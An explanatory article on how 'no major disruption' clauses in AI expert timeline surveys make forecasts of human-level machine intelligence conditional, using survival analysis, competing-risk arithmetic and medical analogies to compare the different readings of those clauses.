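# Disruption clauses in AI timeline questions, and how to turn conditional forecasts into unconditional ones

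## Why a forecast date can depend on an assumption about disruption

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. One question was about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts instructed respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone had put it to use, and to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption."

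In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues combined 1,714 answers to this question into one forecast, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The abstract gives these figures on the condition that "science continues undisrupted". Elsewhere, the paper often gives the 50% chance by 2047 without this condition.

Two respondents can hold the same views about AI even if one thinks civilisation is safe for the rest of the century and the other expects a ruinous war before 2040. If both follow the instruction to assume no major disruption, both can give 2047 as the year of even odds for HLMI. But the respondent who expects the war does not believe that HLMI has a 50% chance of existing by 2047, and you can't tell this from her answer. Anyone who reads the survey result as a plain forecast is assuming that no major disruption will come first,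 which the respondents did not claim.

Working out how much this matters requires a few ideas from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. Medical researchers often use it because patients can die of other causes before they develop the disease being studied.

### Probability curves, medians and hazards

A forecast of when something will happen can be a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that it has happened by then. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. A no-disruption curve assumes that no disruption occurs, and F(t) is its height after t years.

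Each survey respondent gave three estimates, either the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, or the chances of it arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and then averaged the curves.

Headlines usually report the median, the date at which a forecaster's cumulative probability curve crosses 50%. The median leaves out much of the forecast, including how widely the probability is spread. A forecaster who is nearly sure that HLMI will arrive between 2045 and 2049 can have the same median as one who spreads the probability over a century.

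As time passes without the event, the probabilities change, and we can calculate the new ones using conditional probability. The probability of A given B is, among the possible futures where B is true, the share where A is also true, or P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Suppose a forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and a 75% chance by 2071, and 2047 passes without HLMI. The remaining futures had a 50% probability in the original forecast, and those where HLMI arrives by 2071 account for 25 of those 50 percentage points. The chance of arrival in the next 24 years is therefore again 50%.

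The same reasoning applied to a single year gives the hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in that year if it has not happened already. The introductory paper *Survival Analysis Part I* defines it for patients as the probability that someone still under observation at a given time has the event at that time. A hazard of 3% in 2060 means that the event has a 3% chance of happening in 2060 if it has not happened before then. Judged from today, the chance that it will happen in 2060 is lower, because it might happen earlier.

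### An example curve

The simplest forecast has a constant hazard. If the hazard is 2.89% a year, then out of 1,000 equally likely futures, HLMI arrives in about 29 in the first year, which leaves 971. In the second year it arrives in 2.89% of those, or about 28, which leaves 943. After four years 889 futures remain without HLMI, so the chance of arrival within four years is about 11%. After 24 years 495 remain, so the chance of arrival has just passed 50%.

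This count treats each year as a single draw. If HLMI can arrive at any moment during the year, the curve has a compact formula:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.0289t)

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and the 0.0289 is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by 24, which puts the median at 24 years. The two methods differ by half a percentage point at most over these 24 years. The formula gives the following values, with 2023 as the starting year:

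| Years elapsed | Calendar year | Example curve | 2023 survey forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2027 | 10.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 2033 | 25.1% | |
| 24 | 2047 | 50.0% | 50% |
| 48 | 2071 | 75.0% | |
| 80 | 2103 | 90.1% | |

So the 2.89% figure alone very nearly reproduces both dates in Grace and colleagues' abstract. The fit is less of a coincidence than it looks. Any curve with a constant hazard takes about 6.6 times as long to reach 50% as to reach 10%. The survey's forecast for HLMI reached 10% after 4 years and 50% after 24, a ratio of 6. Its separate forecast for the full automation of labor, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, reached 10% after 14 years and 50% after 93, a ratio of 6.6.

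The constant hazard describes the shape of an averaged forecast. It would be implausible as a theory of AI, because it implies that ten more years of research bring HLMI no closer, and hardly anyone who works on the subject believes that. The survey is also three years old, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so the example curve is not an estimate, as of late 2026, of when HLMI will arrive. The curve is useful because anyone can check it with a pocket calculator and easily see how a different assumption about disruption changes it.

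### Events that come first

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) defines a competing event as one "that makes it impossible for the event of interest to occur". In a study of dementia, death from another cause is a competing event. A man who dies of a heart attack at 70 will not develop dementia at 85, though he might have if he had lived.

The effect on the numbers can be large. *Lifetime Risk of Dementia and Alzheimer's Disease* (Seshadri, 1997) estimated dementia risk in two ways, using data on 2,611 participants in the long-running Framingham Study. With other deaths set aside, a 65-year-old man's risk of dementia by age 100 was 32.8%. His risk over his actual remaining lifetime was 10.9%. For a 65-year-old woman, the figures were 45% and 19%. Both calculations are sound, but the larger figures apply only if nobody dies of anything else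 before age 100.

(The vocabulary is treacherous here. Seshadri uses "cumulative incidence" for the hypothetical figure. Many statisticians now use the same term for the actual risk, with competing events allowed to happen, and it has that meaning below.)

A forecaster following a disruption clause, meaning an instruction like the one in the AI Impacts survey, is like the statistician who sets other deaths aside. HLMI is the event of interest, and a catastrophe that ends scientific work for good is a competing event. A recession that slows research for five years is not a competing event, because it delays HLMI without preventing it. The unconditional arrival curve allows for disruptions and is the counterpart of the 10.9%. If the two curves differ only because the unconditional one includes futures that end in catastrophe before HLMI can arrive, it cannot lie above the no-disruption curve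 and will usually lie below it.

When competing events are possible, the hazard is the chance of the event in a given year, given that neither it nor a competing event has happened yet. The cumulative curve can therefore flatten while the hazard rises. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Lifetime risk of incident dementia and incident mild cognitive impairment*, followed more than 4,600 older Americans and found that the share who had developed dementia rose only from 38% at age 95 to 43% at age 105. The hazard of dementia kept rising over those years, but the curve flattened because so few people were still alive and free of dementia. Similarly, a forecaster whose unconditional arrival curve for HLMI levels off late in the century need not believe that AI research will run into difficulty.

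The gap between 100% and the level where the curve flattens is the probability that the event never happens. Du and colleagues estimated that 43% of the people they studied would develop dementia and the other 57% would die without it. A curve that stops at 43% has no median, because at no age has half the group developed the disease. Du and colleagues give a median age at diagnosis of 88, but they took that median only among people who received a diagnosis. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks that HLMI will probably never exist can name a median year for the futures in which it does. Quoting that year without the condition would badly misrepresent her view.

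The example curve has no such gap, because a constant hazard makes arrival certain given unlimited time, and F(t) climbs towards 100%. The survey's method has a similar feature. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that some participants typed "never" or "infinity" when asked for a number of years. The team entered these answers as 100,000,000 years and found that the exact figure did not affect the analysis. But they fitted gamma distributions, which always approach 100% eventually, so the combined forecast can represent "never" only as an extremely late date.

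Not all such doubts concern disruption. A respondent may write "never" because she thinks machines cannot match people at every task, however long science continues undisturbed. The disruption clause gives her no reason to change that answer. But a respondent who writes "never" because she expects civilisation to collapse first has ignored the clause.

### Two uses of a forecast

Which curve a person needs depends on what the forecast is for. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011) make this distinction for medicine in *Competing risks and the clinical community*. Researchers studying what causes a disease, or whether a drug works against it, should look at the event rate among patients who are still at risk. The actual risk, with other causes of death left in, is the natural basis for prognosis and treatment decisions.

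Setting deaths aside can greatly change how dementia risk compares between women and men. *Gender and incidence of dementia in the Framingham Heart Study* (2014), which analyzed 7,901 participants, found similar risks for both sexes once deaths were set aside. The actual lifetime risk at age 45 was 1 in 5 for women and 1 in 10 for men. A health service estimating how many women and men will need dementia care should use the actual risks. But those risks don't prove that women's brains are twice as vulnerable, because men died of heart disease at much higher rates, and the men who survived to old age may have been unusually healthy.

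Someone studying how hard AI is to develop wants to know what people believe about algorithms, computing power and the work still to be done. If two experts agree on all of that but disagree about the risk of nuclear war, their unconditional forecasts will differ for a reason that has nothing to do with AI. The essay *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* defends the no-disruption question for this reason, though it argues strongly against the usual way of phrasing it. When people leave other catastrophes out of their models altogether, they can more easily find where they disagree or adopt one another's view of AI progress.

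A planner, by contrast, needs a forecast that allows for disruption. A government that wants to know how likely its workforce is to face HLMI by 2047 must count the futures in which a catastrophe stops research and HLMI does not arrive. A no-disruption curve leaves these out, so the probability it gives is too high, by an amount that depends on how likely the catastrophes are. Similarly, someone dividing a budget between pandemic defence and preparation for HLMI cannot start from a forecast that assumes there will be no pandemic.

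Some planners can reasonably ignore some disruption scenarios. A pension fund's trustees, for example, may care only about futures in which the economy survives, because a plan for its collapse would be of little use to them. They want a conditional forecast, but they have to state the condition, because "no disruption before 2047" is different from "no disruption before HLMI arrives".

Training in statistics does not seem to protect people from mixing up the two kinds of number. Koller and colleagues examined 50 clinical studies from high-ranking medical journals, all of patients in whom competing events were likely. They found problems with how 35 of the studies handled competing risks. In 24 of those 35, the researchers had estimated risks by a method that treats patients who died of something else as if they had merely left the study and might still develop the disease. Such estimates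 are too high when read as actual risks, and Koller and colleagues warn that doctors who rely on them may treat patients who stand to gain little.

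## The wordings in use and what they rule out

A line or two in a questionnaire makes a forecast conditional, and researchers have not always used the same wording. Some early polls had no disruption clause. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints one such multiple-choice question, from a 2006 conference, about the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 respondents, 50 chose "never". Some of them presumably thought that no machine could do it, while others may have doubted that civilisation would last long enough for anyone to find out. The result does not separate the two groups.

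### The questions in order

In *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom added the condition "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" to their question about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. They defined it as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Participants gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, and could also answer "never". Thirty-five people filled in the form, all from a conference on machine intelligence that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in January 2011.

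In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom sent an online questionnaire to 549 people: participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They received 170 responses. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, a lower bar than AI Impacts later set. They called the 2011 question quite similar to their own, but they rewrote its condition so that respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

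The later wording rules out much more. In 2011, participants had to set aside only global catastrophes that halted progress. From 2012 on, respondents had to set aside any major negative event that disrupted human science, even if it was neither global nor a catastrophe and did not halt progress.

AI Impacts and its collaborators adopted the new wording for their first survey, in 2016. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) based their definition of HLMI on Müller and Bostrom's but made it stricter by requiring every task instead of most professions. The paper omits the disruption clause when it quotes this definition, although the questionnaire included it, and the abstract gives a 50% chance within 45 years without any condition. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked some of the same people the 2016 question again three years later, and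 *Forecasting AI Progress* prints the question in full.

In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the definition of HLMI was followed by the reminder "Think feasibility, not adoption" and then, separately, by the disruption clause, directly above the answer boxes. Other respondents instead got a block of questions about when machines could take over particular occupations, ending with the full automation of labor (FAOL). This block had the same reminder but no disruption clause. The 2023 survey kept this difference, so the FAOL forecasts, which are decades later than the HLMI forecasts, are not conditional in the way the HLMI forecasts are.

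| Survey | Answers | Milestone | Disruption clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35 | Machines can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | "no global catastrophe halts progress" |
| 2012–13 | 170 | Machines can do most professions at least as well as a typical person | "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" |
| 2016, 2022 and 2023, HLMI | 259, 461 and 1,714 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Same as 2012–13 |
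| 2016, 2022 and 2023, FAOL | 97, 202 and 774 | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | None |
| 2019, new respondents | 289 | Machines can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | None |
| 2019, respondents from 2016 | 49 | Same as HLMI in 2016 | Same as 2012–13 |

The 2019 survey asked two groups different questions. Zhang and colleagues gave the old question, with its clause, only to the people they recontacted. New respondents, whose forecasts gave the paper's headline date of 2060, got a new definition of the milestone and no clause. Zhang and colleagues compare this date with 2058, their recalculation of the 2016 result, and conclude that researchers' forecasts had been stable. But the new milestone was easier to reach, which should have made forecasts earlier, and respondents no longer had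 to assume there would be no disruptions, which should have made the forecasts later. The comparison cannot show whether these changes roughly cancelled out or respondents paid little attention to either.

Several of these questionnaires also contain another kind of condition. Before asking about the consequences of HLMI, AI Impacts told respondents to "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point." This rules out the possibility that HLMI never exists, but still allows for wars and pandemics before it does. Someone taking the 2022 survey could see both conditions within two pages.

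The title of the main question about artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has no disruption clause: "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" The forecast is therefore unconditional, and a forecaster who expects a catastrophe to come first should put less probability on every date. Grace and colleagues compare the Metaculus median (2039 in 2023, and 2031 by 2025) with their own median of 2047 for HLMI, but do not mention in that comparison that only their own is conditional. Allowing for disruptions should make a forecast later, so the missing clause cannot explain why the Metaculus date is earlier. Differences in the definition of the milestone and in who was forecasting must outweigh the clause's effect.

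### Hard cases

None of the questionnaires gives an example of a disruption or specifies how bad one must be to count as "major". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, the team tested its questions by having people take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant. This is a good way to catch misunderstood questions, but two people who both understand "major" can still disagree about how bad a disruption must be to qualify.

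The table below applies the two wordings to seven cases. "In" means respondents should still allow for the event when they answer, and "out" means they should assume it away.

| Event before HLMI | 2011 wording | Wording from 2012 on |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war that ends research worldwide | Out | Out |
| A pandemic that slows laboratories for a year | In | Open |
| A regional war that destroys leading chip factories | In | Open |
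| A collapse in funding for AI | In | Probably in |
| Slow stagnation | In | In |
| AI takes over scientific work from people | In | Probably in |
| A deliberate pause, or an agreed limit on AI | In | Open |

The 2011 wording is clearer because it excludes so little. A pandemic that closes laboratories for a year may well be a global catastrophe, but it slows progress without halting it, so participants had no reason to set it aside. Under the later wording, whether a pandemic is excluded depends on what counts as "major" and on whose science counts. A pandemic might close thousands of biology laboratories while most AI researchers carry on from home. That would seriously disrupt human scientific activity but hardly move the date of HLMI, so a respondent would give nearly the same answer however she read the clause.

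The ambiguity matters more for a war over chip production. Suppose fighting destroys the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. Chemists and historians could continue their work, and AI researchers would still have the chips they already owned. On a literal reading, the condition still holds, so respondents should allow for such a war. Yet many AI researchers would surely call it a major negative disruption. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked, for each of several inputs, how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much of it. Respondents thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress more than cuts in funding or researcher effort. If they are right, a chip war could delay HLMI badly, and respondents can't tell from the clause whether to allow for one.

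A collapse in AI funding is somewhat easier to classify. The field would shrink, but science as a whole would go on much as before, so the collapse probably wouldn't count as a major disruption. The 2022 questionnaire supports this reading, because AI Impacts treated funding there as an ordinary input to AI progress, alongside data and algorithms, and forecasters have to predict booms and slumps in such inputs. Still, a researcher whose field lost most of its money might reasonably call that a major disruption.

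Slow stagnation is the only case that seems difficult but has a clear answer under both wordings. If good ideas become harder to find and progress slows a little every year, scientific activity still continues without disruption, so a respondent who expects this should give a later date.

The word "human" causes a problem that few people had reason to worry about in 2012. If AI systems take over most research before they can do every other task, human scientific activity might dwindle while science speeds up. A very literal respondent would have to exclude such futures, although they include some of the fastest routes to HLMI. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this. Later in the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts asked some respondents about a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, so the team had clearly considered this possibility. The word "negative"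 allows another reading, in which a respondent can include these futures because research has not suffered from AI systems taking it over. The 2011 wording avoids the problem because it refers to progress without specifying who makes it.

The hardest case is deliberate restraint. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Such an agreement is not a catastrophe, so the 2011 clause does not exclude it. One could argue that the later wording does not exclude it either, because science as a whole would continue, a safety measure is not negative, and a rule the laboratories negotiated in advance is hardly a disruption. A researcher who had to abandon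 a project because of the agreement might disagree on all three points.

For the 39 narrower tasks in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year, whether or not it would choose to. Under the same rule, HLMI would count as reached once such a laboratory could build it within a year, even if it had promised not to. But respondents to the HLMI question had to set aside only adoption, and they gave the number of years until they expected HLMI "existing". On that reading, a ban on developing such systems would delay the date, but a ban on using finished ones would not. Altman and Brockman's limits concern AI that exceeds human ability, so they might take effect only after HLMI had arrived, depending on where the laboratories set the first limit.

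A respondent's answer may or may not already allow for a pause, a chip war or a funding collapse, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone. Anyone who later adjusts the forecast for these events risks counting them twice.

### What happens to "never"

Respondents who accept the disruption clause can still doubt that human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will ever arrive, and the format of the question determines whether their answers show this doubt. In the 2011 poll, two of the 35 responses implied that HLMI was impossible, and another three implied that the chance of ever reaching it was between 50% and 90%. Sandberg and Bostrom reported these five responses separately from the dates.

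Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000 for each probability, or tick a box marked "never". Ticking "never" at the 90% mark means only that the respondent's probability of HLMI arriving never reaches 90%, so she sees a more than 10% chance that it never arrives.

| Mark | Ticked "never" | Implied chance that HLMI never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 people (1.2%) | More than 90% |
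| 50% | 7 people (4.1%) | More than 50% |
| 90% | 28 people (16.5%) | More than 10% |

These respondents had just read an instruction to assume that science continues. If they followed it, about one in six had substantial doubts for reasons other than war or collapse.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" ticks out of their averages. This barely changes the median for the 50% mark, where seven of 170 answers are missing. The effect is larger for the 90% mark, where 28 people ticked "never" and at most 142 gave a year. The published median is 2075. If those 28 were counted as later than everyone else, the median for all 170 would be later than about 60% of the dates given, which puts it some way after 2075.

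The counts may also be too low. In an earlier question about which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents (about 30 people) selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only two ticked "never" at the 10% mark. Some of the 30 may have clicked carelessly or taken the option to mean something milder. People who thought the whole subject misguided may not have replied at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he would not think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire".

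AI Impacts provides no such box. Half of its respondents give years for fixed probabilities, and some of them type "never" where a number is expected. In the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with the latest year any other respondent had given. In 2023, they used 100 million years instead. They then fitted gamma curves, all of which eventually rise to 100%.

If the number used in place of "never" is large enough, this has little effect over the periods people care about. For a respondent who gives a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years but answers "never" for both 50% and 90%, the best-fitting gamma curve reaches 10% after ten years, but only about 13% after a century and 17% after a thousand years. It keeps rising, but is nearly flat for the rest of this century.

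The problem is more serious for the other half of the respondents, who give probabilities for fixed years and have nowhere to write "never". For HLMI the years are 10, 20 and 40 from the date of the survey, and for the other milestones 50 replaces 40. Suppose that a respondent answers 30%, 45% and 50%, because she believes that HLMI will come fairly soon or not at all. Her probabilities have almost stopped rising by year 40, but the best-fitting gamma curve reaches about two-thirds after a century and continues towards 100%, purely because of the choice of curve.

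Zhang and colleagues also used gamma curves, and they suspect that this drawback is partly why their combined forecast rises so steeply. The combined curve was less steep when they used a smoothing method that assumes no particular shape. They advise readers to keep the problem in mind when looking at dates far in the future.

For the 2023 survey, the warning matters less for HLMI than for FAOL. The HLMI median, 24 years after the survey, lies between two of the years that respondents judged directly. The FAOL median is 93 years after the survey, but the fixed-years group judged no year later than the fiftieth, so for that half of the sample the curve at the median is entirely extrapolated. The same is true of the HLMI curve beyond 2063, which is probably too high there even as a no-disruption curve, because some respondents did not think HLMI was certain to arrive.

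### The age of the 2023 answers

AI Impacts says it ran the survey again in 2024, with results "coming soon". The journal article that Grace and colleagues published in October 2025 covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so its newest answers date from October 2023. Such forecasts can go out of date fast. The median for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 in the about fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

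One of the 39 narrower tasks shows how much has changed since. The 2023 respondents considered an AI that receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solves one without further human input. The combined forecast gave even odds of this happening within 27 years, by about 2050, according to the preprint of Grace and colleagues' article. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026).

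If the hazard is constant, as in the example curve, a task with a median forecast of 27 years would still have had about a 7% chance of arriving within three. With 39 tasks on the list, a few early arrivals would not be very surprising. Researchers' forecasts had not always been too late, either. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had expected about four of the 2016 survey's milestones to be reached by the start of 2022, but only two had been, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

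The order of the forecasts is harder to excuse. In aggregate, the 2023 respondents expected HLMI after 24 years and an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem after 27, so they expected machines to surpass people at every task before they could do this one. AI has now solved such a problem, but it still cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondents evidently misjudged how hard mathematics would be for AI compared with other human work, and their HLMI dates depended on the same kind of judgement.

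## Three meanings of "assuming no disruption"

A respondent who knows which events to set aside still has to decide how to set them aside. She can imagine a world in which disruptions never happen, or she can keep her view of the real world and consider only the futures that escape disruption. The two methods can produce dates years apart.

Let A be the date when HLMI would arrive if nothing disrupted research, and D the date when the first disruption would strike, whether or not HLMI already existed by then. Suppose for now that every disruption ends AI research for good, so that HLMI actually arrives only if A comes before D. A disruption clause can then mean any of three things:

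| Reading | What the respondent assumes | Probability she gives for year t |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Removal | Disruptions do not exist | F(t) |
| 2. Survival | No disruption has happened by year t | P(A ≤ t given D > t) |
| 3. AI first | HLMI arrives before any disruption | P(A ≤ t given A < D) |

On the removal reading, a respondent estimating the chance of HLMI by 2047 imagines a world without wars and pandemics and asks how far AI research would get by then. On the survival reading, she keeps those risks in, considers only the futures that reach 2047 without a disruption, and estimates the share of them in which HLMI exists. On the AI-first reading, she considers only the futures in which HLMI comes before any disruption, even if it takes until 2150, and estimates the share in which it arrives by 2047. Since disruptions here are permanent, these are all the futures in which HLMI ever arrives,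 so her estimates for different years form an arrival-conditional curve.

The last two meanings differ for a future with HLMI in 2035 and a nuclear war in 2040. It counts as a future where HLMI comes before any disruption, but not as one that reaches 2047 without a disruption.

### Alice and the nuclear war

*Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues against asking for the AI-first date. It objects to the word "first" in a question about the date by which someone gives artificial general intelligence (AGI, which the essay leaves undefined) a 50% chance of arriving, "conditioned on no other form of civilizational collapse happening first".

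In the essay's example, a forecaster called Alice would think AGI equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years if she ignored nuclear war. If she ignored AGI, she would think an extinction-level nuclear war certain within the same 100 years, and equally likely at any time. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first prevents the other.

With war removed, Alice's median for AGI is 50 years. But AGI that would arrive in year 10 has a 90% chance of coming before the war, while AGI that would arrive in year 90 has a 10% chance. Early arrivals are therefore overrepresented among the futures in which AGI comes first.

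To find the new median, write u for a fraction of the century. The chance that AGI arrives within that fraction and also comes before the war is u − u²/2. Over the whole century this comes to 1/2, because the two events are equally likely to be first. Dividing one by the other gives 2u − u², which reaches 50% when u is about 0.293. So Alice's median, given that AGI comes first, is 29.3 years. (The essay says 33 years, but that is the average arrival date in those futures, not the median. The slip makes the effect look smaller than it is.)

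Alice's views about AI are the same in both answers. Her date is earlier only because of the risk of war, and it would be earlier still if she thought war more likely in the early decades. Someone who saw only the 29-year answer would think she was optimistic about AI research.

A comment under the essay describes another oddity. Suppose you expect a person to set foot on another planet in about 50 years if all goes well, but you fear some event that would delay it. The worse you imagine that event to be, the later your date gets, until the event is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. The condition then excludes it, and your date jumps earlier. This happens on all three readings, since each needs a line between bad events that count as catastrophes and those that don't. Your date falls back to 50 years on the removal reading and below 50 on the AI-first reading.

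The essay proposes a different procedure. Alice draws a random future from those she considers possible. If it ends in nuclear war in year 30, she throws it away and draws another, but only from futures in which neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened by year 30. She repeats this until she has a future that ends with AGI. Without that restriction, she might replace the war future with one in which AGI arrives in year 5, and her dates would follow the AI-first reading. This procedure gives Alice a median of 50 years.

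One commenter agrees that Alice would answer 50 but finds it unclear what the procedure measures if the same political or technological developments affect both dates. The commenter thinks it would be simpler to ask what Alice would predict about AGI with the other considerations removed.

Another suggests keeping the futures in which AGI comes first but giving them unequal weights. This works if each future counts in inverse proportion to its chance of escaping the war. AGI in year 80 has a one-in-five chance of coming before Alice's war, so each such future counts five times, once for itself and four times for those the war cut off. The dates are then spread evenly over the century again. (The comment actually proposes dividing by the chance that war does come before AGI, which would make the median even earlier.)

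### The example curve with a 1% disruption hazard

We can add an independent disruption hazard of 1% a year to the example curve's 2.89%. The 1% is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate.

On the removal reading, the 1% plays no part, so the median stays at 24 years.

On the survival reading, the definition of conditional probability gives

P(A ≤ t given D > t) = P(A ≤ t and D > t) / P(D > t).

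Because the dates are independent, the numerator is P(A ≤ t) × P(D > t). The disruption terms cancel, leaving F(t), so the median is again 24 years. After 24 years, 78.7% of futures have had no disruption, and HLMI has arrived in half of those, or 39.3% of all futures.

The AI-first calculation has one more step. For HLMI to arrive at time s and come before any disruption, research must have gone s years without either event. The rate of such arrivals at time s is 0.0289 × e^(−0.0289s) × e^(−0.01s). Adding these up from the start to year t gives

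P(A ≤ t and A < D) = (0.0289/0.0389) × (1 − e^(−0.0389t)).

Given unlimited time, this rises to 0.0289/0.0389, or about 74%, which is the chance that HLMI comes first. Dividing by that chance leaves

P(A ≤ t given A < D) = 1 − e^(−0.0389t),

and the median is 0.693/0.0389, or 17.8 years.

Counting futures gives the same answer. Of 1,000 futures, about 29 get HLMI in the first year and 10 get a disruption, which leaves about 961 with neither. Each year after that, 3.89% of the remaining futures get one or the other, and about 74% of those get HLMI. Because that share stays constant, half of the futures that will ever get HLMI first have got it once half of all the futures have had either event, which takes about 18 years.

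With 2023 as the starting year, the readings compare as follows:

| Calendar year | Removal and survival | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| 2033 | 25.1% | 32.2% |
| 2047 | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| 2071 | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| 2103 | 90.1% | 95.5% |

The median moves from 2047 to about 2041, although the assumptions about AI haven't changed. On the AI-first reading, a forecaster who puts the disruption hazard at 2% a year would report a median of 14.2 years, and one who puts it at 5% would report 8.8. The second forecaster's median suggests that HLMI is close, even though she gives it only a 37% chance of ever arriving.

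The removal and survival readings agree here partly because D is defined as the date when a disruption would strike whether or not HLMI existed. In Alice's world, AGI prevents the war. If HLMI similarly ended all risk of disruption, futures with an early HLMI would face no disruptions after it arrived, while futures without HLMI would remain at risk. HLMI would then be more common among the undisrupted futures, and the survival median would fall to 21.9 years. At 21.9 years, HLMI would have arrived in 42.6% of futures, disruptions would have ended research in 14.8%, and neither would have happened in the remaining 42.6%.

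The removal and survival readings can also give different answers if the dates of HLMI and the disruption are correlated. *Comparative Review of Modern Competing Risk Methods in High-dimensional Settings* (2025) repeats the well-known objection that, in models that give each competing event its own underlying date, observed data cannot reveal the correlation between the dates. If a war stops AI research, for example, nobody learns when HLMI would have arrived.

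### The same choice in medicine

Drug regulators want researchers to make this choice explicitly. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) tells them to define exactly what a trial is meant to estimate, including how they will treat events that interfere, such as a patient dying or needing another drug. One option, the "hypothetical strategy", is the removal reading, in which researchers estimate what would have happened without the event.

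The guideline warns that the scenario itself needs spelling out. The words "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable, or that this patient doesn't need it. The first changes the situation of every patient, including the very ill, while the second picks out patients who are probably doing well already. A disruption clause has the same ambiguity. Science might continue undisrupted because nothing can disrupt it, or because the world has been lucky.

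van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, apply the guideline's distinctions to forecasts for individual patients. They studied 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, with death as the event of interest and a kidney transplant as the event that might come first. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, they estimated a 59–62% chance of dying within ten years if transplants did not exist. At the transplant rates of the time, the chance of dying before getting one was 34%. The chance of still being alive without a transplant after ten years was 5%.

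These figures also show that looking only at patients who never had a transplant overstates the risk of death in a world without transplants. Out of 100 such 50-year-olds, about 39 have no transplant within ten years, and 34 of those 39 are dead. That is 87%, far above the 59–62% risk in a world without transplants. The figure is so high because patients who die before getting a transplant can't receive one later, so they stay in the group without one. In the same way, HLMI is overrepresented among undisrupted futures if its arrival ends the risk of disruption.

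Researchers make this mistake in practice. Van Geloven and colleagues report that, of 16 published models for predicting death on dialysis, three came from studies that excluded patients who later had transplants. Another five came from studies that did not report how they handled transplants. To estimate the risk without transplants, van Geloven and colleagues sometimes weighted patients by the inverse of their probability of not yet having had one. This is in effect the correction the LessWrong commenter was looking for.

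Specialists can also describe a removal figure in words that suggest a different quantity. In *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock followed 156,245 Danish patients who had had a blood clot in a vein. The ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or cardiovascular death was 30.7% with deaths from other causes set aside, and 23.5% with them allowed for. They say that the method behind the larger figure gives the risk "among participants who do not have a competing risk event". Read literally, this means dropping the 75,385 patients who died of other causes. Of the remaining 80,860, 29,665 (37%) had a cardiovascular event, even though the study followed many of them for less than ten years. The 30.7% estimates the risk in a world without other deaths, and it is a good estimate only if the patients who died of other causes would otherwise have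 had the same cardiovascular risk as the rest.

### Does removing a cause make sense?

Critics of the removal reading object that it describes no real world. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* explains that a risk "under elimination" of other deaths has a clear meaning only if someone can say how those deaths would be eliminated, and usually nobody can. Less drastic events raise the same problem. In a study of infections that patients catch in hospital, going home is a competing event, and eliminating it would mean keeping everyone in hospital, including those who have recovered.

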